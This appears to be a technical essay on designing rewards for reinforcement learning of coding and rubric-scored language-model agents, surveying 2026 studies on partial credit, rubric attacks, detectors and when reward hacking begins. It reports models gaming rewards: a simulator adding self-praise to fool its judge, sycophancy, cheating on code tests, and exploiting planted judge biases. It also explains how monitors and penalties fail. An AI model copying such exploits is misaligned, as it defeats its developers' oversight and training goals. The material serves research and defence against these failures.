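A designer can make silent groups less common by giving partial credit for the main criterion and using another criterion as the gate. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) did this with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks of the kind they used and so has a commercial interest in the result.

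The training set had 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change a real code repository, and hidden tests checked the new behaviour while other tests checked that existing features still worked. In the other 700, the agent had to produce something in a command-line environment, and a hidden program scored the result on several criteria. If $F_j$ is the score on new check $j$ and there are $n$ such checks, the reward is

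$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j & \text{if every existing test passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the repository example, E is the gate and N gives partial credit. A rollout that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks no existing tests earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. An agent that changes nothing passes the gate but also earns 0, because the new checks fail on the original code. The command-line tasks had no existing tests and therefore no gate.

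Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained the model for one pass through the tasks, using groups of eight rollouts and a method that computes advantages the way GRPO does. They compared the trained model with the original on six benchmarks. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | p-value |
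|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

Several of these results are uncertain on their own. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model went from solving one task to solving five. But together they are good evidence of improvement. The average gain was 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, leaving out Terminal-Bench 3 because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of it. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, and two used agent software that the model had not trained with. The trained model also took fewer steps. Its median fell by 35% on DeepSWE, to 98, and by 24% on Terminal-Bench 3, to 78.

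The original model's failures show why partial credit might help. In 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task listed 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. A pass/fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that passes 121 tests and one that passes none, so it can't reinforce the better attempt.

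But no run isolates the effect of the reward. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained the model once and compared it only with the original, so the gains could come from task quality, the partial credit, the gate, or reinforcement learning in general. They link the trained model's more careful behaviour to features of the tasks and the reward, but this is their interpretation of selected tasks that only the trained model solved. A second run on the same tasks with a pass/fail reward would have given much better evidence of the reward's effect.

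### A direct test of partial credit

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a controlled comparison of two rewards, using smaller models and simpler programming tasks. The models trained on the same problems with either a pass/fail reward for passing every test or a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. Each group had 16 rollouts. The results are averages over two sets of new problems, and pass@16 is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries.

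| Model, trained with GRPO | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made the DeepSeek model learn faster at first, but the version trained with the pass/fail reward caught up. By the end, 97% of the training problems could be solved by both versions or by neither. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not help, and neither did switching to the pass/fail reward after a third of the training.

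The fraction of tests passed provided more information, with 77.5% of the groups that weren't silent containing at least three different rewards. But Li, Liu and colleagues argue that this information was often misleading. A crude method that works only on small inputs may pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct program with one bug fails most of them. When no rollout in a group passes every test, the updates from different partial solutions also tend to cancel out.

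This result may not carry over to Surge AI's tasks. In a typical programming puzzle, many tests check the same requirement on different inputs, whereas Surge AI's experts wrote separate checks for separate requirements. Meeting 18 of 20 requirements is probably closer to success than passing 90% of the tests with the wrong algorithm. Even so, the result is a good reason not to attribute Surge AI's gains to partial credit without a similar test.

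### Scoring how the agent worked

Partial credit can also depend on how the agent worked. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, train software agents with a rubric for each task. The rubric covers matters such as whether the agent looked in the right files, made the expected kind of change and avoided repeating useless tests. Although *SWE-TRACE* describes this as feedback on intermediate steps, the training reward comes from a model that scores the whole rollout after it ends. If $s$ is that score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

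$$R = \begin{cases} (1-b)\,s & \text{if the final tests fail,} \\ b + (1-b)\,s & \text{if they pass,} \end{cases}$$

with $b$ between 0.5 and 1. If $b$ is 0.7, failed rollouts earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so every success outranks every failure.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.9% when trained with this reward and 36.2% when trained on the final tests alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.5% and 61.1%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model had solved 37.8%, so training on the tests alone seems to have made it slightly worse. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, though both models did better with this reward.

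The rubric also gives an agent a new way to earn reward without solving anything. With $b$ at 0.7, an agent that never succeeds but satisfies the whole rubric averages 0.3, as much as one that ignores the rubric and succeeds 43% of the time. When every rollout in a group fails, the reward gap between success and failure doesn't protect against this, because the rubric alone determines the advantages and GRPO scales them up to full size by dividing by the standard deviation.

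### TIER: when success is almost impossible at first

Some tasks require an agent to use the result of one tool call in the next, for example to find a flight's destination before looking up the weather there. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such tasks, which needed up to six calls. Before training, and without examples in the prompt, the model solved about half of the one-call tasks and none of the longer ones. With a reward for the answer alone, nearly every group of attempts at a longer task would therefore have given no learning signal.

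The TIER reward is worth up to 10 points, which Kulkarni and colleagues rescale to a maximum of 1. The model earns 1 point for output in the right format, up to 3 for calls that name real tools and give them suitable inputs, 1 if every call runs without an error, and 5 for the correct answer. Programs check the whole sequence once, after the model has written it. They don't compare the calls with a reference solution, so any route to the right answer can earn the full reward.

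| Calls needed | Format and answer only | With successful execution | With valid calls | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 87.3% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

This effect is far larger than the one Li, Liu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their models could already solve many of the problems, so the pass/fail reward had successes to reinforce. The parts of the TIER reward are also prerequisites for a correct answer, since calling a tool that doesn't exist can't help produce one. Passing half the tests with the wrong algorithm isn't necessarily a step towards the right one.

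The model still gamed the intermediate rewards. When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded successful execution without checking the calls, the model sent most questions to a few tools that rarely produced errors, and answered incorrectly. When they gave the final answer less weight, the model collected the intermediate rewards without getting the answer right, so they made the answer worth half the total.

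The improvement was smaller outside the researchers' own simulated tools. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, the model scored 64.3% before training, 66.3% with the simple reward and 68.9% with TIER. Kulkarni and colleagues tested only one size of model, and their tools always gave the same result for the same call, unlike many real tools.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: slow comparisons and self-praise

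In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team trained a simulator to predict how an agent's environment would respond. In one version of the reward, a judge saw the true response and gave a 1 if the current model's prediction was closer to it than a prediction from the model at the start of training, and a 0 otherwise. The simulator learned slowly. The team attributes this to both the sparse signal and the judge, whose choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the slow learning came from sparsity alone. Another version, which asked a judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, hardly worked at all.

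Scores on five dimensions led to steadier learning, but the simulator learned to raise them by adding praise for its own output to its predictions, such as a statement that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Besides mixing in a program's verdicts, the team removed the simulator's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the environment's response was predictable, so praise there earned nothing. An agent could do the same as the simulator in its final report to a judge.

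### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long added intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can easily change what the agent learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards a goal but got no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

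Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the additional reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 1, the agent earns the increase in potential when it makes progress and pays it back when it loses ground. Over a rollout from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

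$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation works when $\gamma$ is below 1. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, this shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of future reward, which gives the agent a head start.

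Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee under GRPO, but it doesn't speed up learning. GRPO uses only the total reward of each rollout, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every total and leaves the advantages unchanged, so a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward still provides no learning signal. Potential-based shaping can help only when the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

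Partial credit at the end of a rollout changes the total reward. This can provide a training signal when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise score the same, but it can also change which method scores highest. Suppose one method passes all the tests 30% of the time and none otherwise, while another always passes the first half and never the rest. A pass/fail reward gives the first method an average of 0.3 and the second 0. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives them 0.3 and 0.5, so training would favour the method that never solves the task.

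*RefineRL* (2026) reduces this risk by squaring the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. In the example, the second way then earns 0.25, less than the first, but it would again earn more if it passed 60% of the tests. Other schemes give much more credit to programs that achieve very little. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program that runs and prints any output earns 0.6 out of 1, even if it passes no tests.

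### The history of hand-tuned rewards

Experts often get such schemes wrong even on simple problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with training or research experience in the field, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent should be hungry for as little time as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

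Any of the available learning methods could have succeeded with the simple reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry. Yet 97% of the participants designed a more complicated reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy for that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants ranked how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

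Rewards that worked with one learning method often did worse with others. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice when Booth and colleagues tested both with standard learning methods. In a separate experiment, the same reward led to a score of 232,055 with one method and 107 with another.

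The study used only one small environment and older learning methods, but a similar effect appears in the programming experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues. Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO much more than under RLOO, a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Designers who change the training method should therefore retest the partial credit.

### When almost no rollout earns anything

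If nearly every group gives no learning signal, the designer can start with easier tasks and add harder ones as the policy improves. *GanitLLM* (2026) compared this approach, called a curriculum, with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems in Bengali. On the easier of two test sets, ordinary GRPO caught up after several hundred updates. On the harder set, only the model trained with the curriculum kept improving. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen also used a simple curriculum, putting the repository tasks first because the original model passed them slightly more often.

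Another way to make a task easier is to give the agent part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts rollouts from the opening of a reference solution. On a set of hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% with 16 tries at each. Providing the opening made many of the remaining problems solvable often enough to learn from, although a longer opening occasionally failed to help.

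A supervised warm-up trains the model to imitate successful examples before reinforcement learning begins. The TIER experiments suggest that this can be enough to get reinforcement learning started. The untrained model solved none of the two-call tasks without examples, but 72% of them with three worked examples in its prompt. It evidently could solve them but almost never tried the right approach on its own. The benefit of a warm-up may not show on familiar tasks. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains models for operations research, a model without a warm-up scored slightly higher on problems like those in training, but the warm-up was critical on a harder set of new problems.

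The designer can also give partial credit for the gating criterion. Suppose N on the harder feature consists of ten tests, and a quarter of honest attempts pass at least one of them. If the reward is the fraction of those tests passed, and E must still hold, one attempt in five earns some reward. About 17% of groups of eight then contain no rewarded attempt, compared with 85% with the gate on N. The ten tests should check separate requirements as far as possible, so that passing more of them means being closer to a working feature. The designer should also track how often rollouts pass all ten, because the average fraction can keep rising while the agent finishes no more features.

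## How can criteria be made harder to game?

The weights and the rule for combining criteria determine how much reward an agent gains from exploiting a loophole. The loophole itself comes from the criteria, so the designer's first chance to remove it is while writing them.

### Writing the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* reproduces the 16 criteria for a medical question in the *RubricHub* data. The question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires an explanation that the injury becomes unlikely in older children because the bone widens and the ligament strengthens, so an answer must contain some medical content to meet it. Another requires only that two technical names for the injury appear at least twice each, which an answer can do by repeating them anywhere. Two criteria require a short, focused answer, while several others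 reward extra material, such as a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors.

Criteria are safer when they name the required claim and its reason, or set a test that only real work would pass. In the repository example, a test that merely mentions the export could satisfy "adds a test for the export", so a safer criterion is "adds a test that fails if the export drops a record".

Mehta and colleagues describe how the experts at Surge AI write criteria. The experts first read several models' answers and restate what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish, but their message includes a fluent Spanish summary of an economics article. A criterion based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The experts also put the correct answer into each factual criterion, so the judge only has to compare the response with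 it rather than recall it.

They then test each criterion on the judge. They grade a reference answer by hand and check that the judge gives the same grade, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. Defining alliteration as repeated stressed consonants at the start of words fixed this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used similar edits to test a whole reward before training.

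This takes a lot of expert time. One expert wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The rubrics had a median of 19 criteria. After training on 1,000 of these prompts, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two tests that other organisations wrote, so it learned something that applies beyond these rubrics. But these figures compare the model before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from testing the criteria.

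Deciding how finely to divide the criteria is harder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges tend to credit a criterion when an answer meets only part of it, which is a reason to split criteria. But Mehta and colleagues warn that splitting them as far as possible gives credit to confidently wrong answers that resemble right ones. A designer can avoid both problems by asking the judge about each part separately and giving the reward only when all the parts hold.

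A rubric should also state what the agent must not do, such as edit the existing tests. A reward can either give credit for avoiding an error or subtract points for making it. GRPO treats these the same, because the two versions differ by the same constant for every rollout in a group. The choice matters if the designer stops the reward from falling below zero, as the usual formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does. An answer that already scores zero then loses nothing by making another mistake.

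### Choosing between programs and judges

A program is better for checking plain facts about the result, such as whether a test passes or a file has changed. Programs typically err by checking too little. Because the gap is the same every time, a policy that finds it can exploit it on every task, but the designer can also close it permanently by adding a test.

Checking meaning requires a judge model, and these judges typically err by being too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on medical answers from an untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. A small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly rejected only 1.0%.

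Training makes the leniency worse. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, a model was trained for 600 updates with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a medical test afterwards, GPT-4o-mini credited 41.5% of the criteria when a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected them. The reverse happened for only 2.5%. Developers often train with a weak judge because strong ones cost more, and Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

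### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose cheating earns $c$ on average and honest work earns $h$. A monitor flags a share $d$ of the cheating rollouts and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the honest ones, and each flag costs $P$. Cheating earns less than honest work when

$$c - dP < h - fP, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > \frac{c-h}{d-f}.$$

If the monitor makes no false accusations, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating. Under the gate on N in the repository example, a faked export averages 0.77 and an honest attempt 0.26, so the gain is 0.51.

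| Fakes flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Penalty must exceed | Honest average at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0% | 1.70 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.04 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 15% | 3.40 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the penalty that deters faking also makes honest attempts worse than doing nothing, assuming the monitor never flags an agent that changes no code. A penalty can deter faking and still leave honest work worthwhile only if $d/f > c/h$. Here, the monitor must flag fakes about three times as often as honest attempts. If it doesn't, no penalty of any size will work, and the designer needs a better monitor.

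A large penalty also slows learning under GRPO. In the group where two of eight rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, giving one of the failures −2 for a violation lowers the advantage of each success from +1.73 to +1.15 and raises that of the other failures from −0.58 to 0. Most of the signal in that group then concerns the violation.

The detection rate $d$ can also fall during training, because training reinforces the violations that the monitor misses. A designer who calculated the penalty from the untrained policy's violations should measure $d$ again as training goes on.

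### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers often have language models write rubrics because experts are expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests how easily such rubrics can be exploited on tasks that cannot be completed as asked. Each task comes with evidence and a certificate that lists which claims an answer may and may not make. On 45 selected tasks, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of the rubrics written by each model tested, but none of the rubrics that followed the certificates. The exact rates are unreliable because they depend on how the researchers verified an exploit. Changing only the verification method gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same rubrics, answers and scores.

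Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such weaknesses before training and repair them. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model first writes a rubric from the question. Then two steps alternate:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. The attack succeeds if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.
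2. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric catches the error.

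The researchers measured rubric quality by how often each rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, across nine sets of comparisons. Rubrics written directly from the question did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws, so complete, deliberately bad answers were important. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests.

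The researchers then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% before training to 30.2% with the direct rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones.

There is some evidence that the benefit extends to other fields. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the same model scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training with direct rubrics and 32.2 after training with repaired ones. The other two models also did best with RubricArmor. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track how the reward and an independent score diverged during training, so the evidence that RubricArmor reduces hacking is indirect. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, and the second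 judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

In the repository example, the designer could likewise ask a second agent to write an export that passes N but loses data on real records, then add a test that catches the data loss.

### Changing the criteria at every step

A repaired rubric still rewards the same criteria throughout training. At each update, *Rubric Dropout* drops a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All the rollouts in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is dropped. The method takes one line of code and needs no extra judging, since the judge already marks all the criteria in one call.

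The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they tested the policy on questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak.

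The table shows the stronger judge's scores. The late scores are averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
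| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in most cases without slowing early learning. But the peak without dropout was higher than every late score with it. A designer who can detect the peak would gain more by stopping training there than by using dropout, though the peak is somewhat overstated because it was chosen from 30 noisy measurements. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

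Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the whole requirement at once, and it raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But nearly every result comes from a single run. In the one case with two runs of ordinary dropout, the 4-billion-parameter model's medical scores were 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than most of the medical gains.

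There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest protection from dropping criteria at random. On average, it shrinks all the reward differences in a group by the same factor, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A shortcut that raises the reward under the full rubric therefore still raises it on average. Dropping criteria only makes that gain less consistent, especially when the shortcut depends on a single criterion. This is consistent with the method's failure in Li and colleagues' tests, where rewards had just two criteria.

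### Reducing the reward of suspected exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector and uses it to reduce the reward, which comes from a learned reward model instead of a rubric. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the reward model. A small network called the Auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activations to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. The Hacker also gets a higher reward for escaping detection, so each has to keep improving against the other.

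In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards. If $R$ is negative, a suspicious response would get a better score than a trustworthy one.

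The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
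| Code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Increasing the severity $\gamma$ at first reduced hacking and made the policy more useful. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. Above these values, hacking kept falling, but the policy became less useful because the gate also reduced the reward for honest responses. At $\gamma = 5$, a response with $A = 0.9$ would keep only 59% of its reward.

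At the best setting for code, honest responses kept 80.5% of their reward on average and exploits kept 7.3%. At those rates, cheating would earn more reward than honest work only if its original reward were more than 11 times as large. The policy still cheated in 18.4% of cases, probably in part because the Auditor misclassified 5% to 6% of responses. An exploit misclassified as honest keeps most of its reward.

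The protection is weaker against kinds of cheating that the Auditor has not seen. In a separate comparison, ordinary training led to cheating on 61.3% of code tests. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced this to 48.2%, and one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. The method took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. It also requires access to the reward model's activations, so it cannot be used with judges available only through an online service.

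### What determines when hacking begins

A loophole can exist for a long time before the policy uses it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments on what determines the delay. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write short texts. Part of the reward came from visible checks, such as "exactly five sentences" or "no commas". The rest was a hidden bonus for using one arbitrary word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentioned.

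Rarer words took longer to spread, but they still spread. In stories about an ancient forest, with no checks, the model used "midnight" in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 updates. It used "Tuesday" in 0.16% before training and in 47.7% after 100 updates. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a much rarer shortcut took over only somewhat later.

The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the model learned the hack. "Silver" appeared in half the texts after 38 updates when the visible score required passing every check, which the model almost never managed. It took 47 updates when only the easiest check counted, which the model always passed. It took 77 when the visible score was the average of seven checks, on which the model could gradually improve. If all the texts in a group have the same visible score, the hidden word alone determines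 their advantages. Moderate difficulty delayed the hack but did not prevent it. Prime Intellect concludes that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as specification.

When Prime Intellect added a check forbidding any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model hacked more readily. The company's explanation is that the new check made the visible score harder to improve, so the hidden bonus had more influence. The check didn't deter the hack because its penalty was too small. If the visible score is the average of ten checks and the hidden bonus has weight $w$, using "silver" loses at most $(1-w)/10$ and gains $w$, so the total reward rises whenever $w$ is more than about 9%.

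Warning the model in the prompt also failed. With an instruction not to write about metals, use of the hack rose sharply after 41 updates instead of 64, and a model with 3 billion parameters showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Mentioning metals may have made related words more likely. These models are very small and the shortcut is a single word, so larger models may respond differently to warnings. A run costs less than a dollar and takes under half an hour, so a designer can easily try a new reward this way first.

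In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant biases in a judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge finds a particular feature, such as self-praise or a friendly closing phrase. They consider hacking to have started once the bonus has clearly raised the total score and the feature is common among high-scoring answers.

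A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model exploited the bias in six of eight settings. How long it took to do so depended on how often the feature already accompanied good work. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 updates. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began (update) |
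|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

When a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces both together, and the policy finds the bonus sooner. Early in a run, a designer can calculate this ratio for features that the judge is likely to favour, such as disclaimers or headings, and monitor those with high ratios. A run that shows no hacking after 200 updates may still be hacked later, as three of the six runs were.

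Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. It compares early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, then counts how often the shortcut appears to estimate when it began to spread. The best version's estimates were off by 20 updates on average, and each run cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which read a fixed sample of answers from each stage separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features are also easier to count than a subtle loss of accuracy.

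### Why a held-out measure is needed, and how it wears out

In CHERRL, the researchers know which flaw the policy is exploiting because they planted it. In an ordinary run, the reward can rise because the policy is doing better work or because it has got better at cheating, and the designer needs a held-out measure to tell which. *Rubric Dropout* used one with different questions, different criteria and a different judge. The second judge can be imperfect, since being too generous by a constant amount can't make its scores fall while the training reward rises.

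A held-out measure can still fail if it shares a weakness with the reward. In the CHERRL experiments on following instructions, a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, while a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers (10.5 versus 8.5), so a designer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have chosen the hacked model.

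Even a good measure loses its value if the designer repeatedly uses it to choose between rewards. Suppose the designer compares 20 equally good reward designs by testing each resulting policy on 500 questions, and each policy has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 4 points too high on average by luck, so the designer will overestimate the design they pick.

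Adding more questions reduces this error but doesn't remove bias in the measure itself. If the measure slightly favours long answers, a designer who repeatedly picks the reward with the highest score will tend to pick rewards that produce long answers, even if no policy is ever trained on the measure. These choices exploit the bias as training would, but more slowly. They include stopping training at the peak score, adjusting a weight and replacing a judge, if the measure guided those decisions.

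The remedy is to keep two measures, one for everyday decisions and another for rare final checks. In the repository example, the designer could compare rewards using hidden tests on projects that the agent never trained on. For the final check, the maintainers could compare changes the agent made before and during training, which would take too much of their time for everyday decisions. If their verdict leads the designer to change the reward, the final check on the next version needs new tasks, because the old ones helped to shape it.
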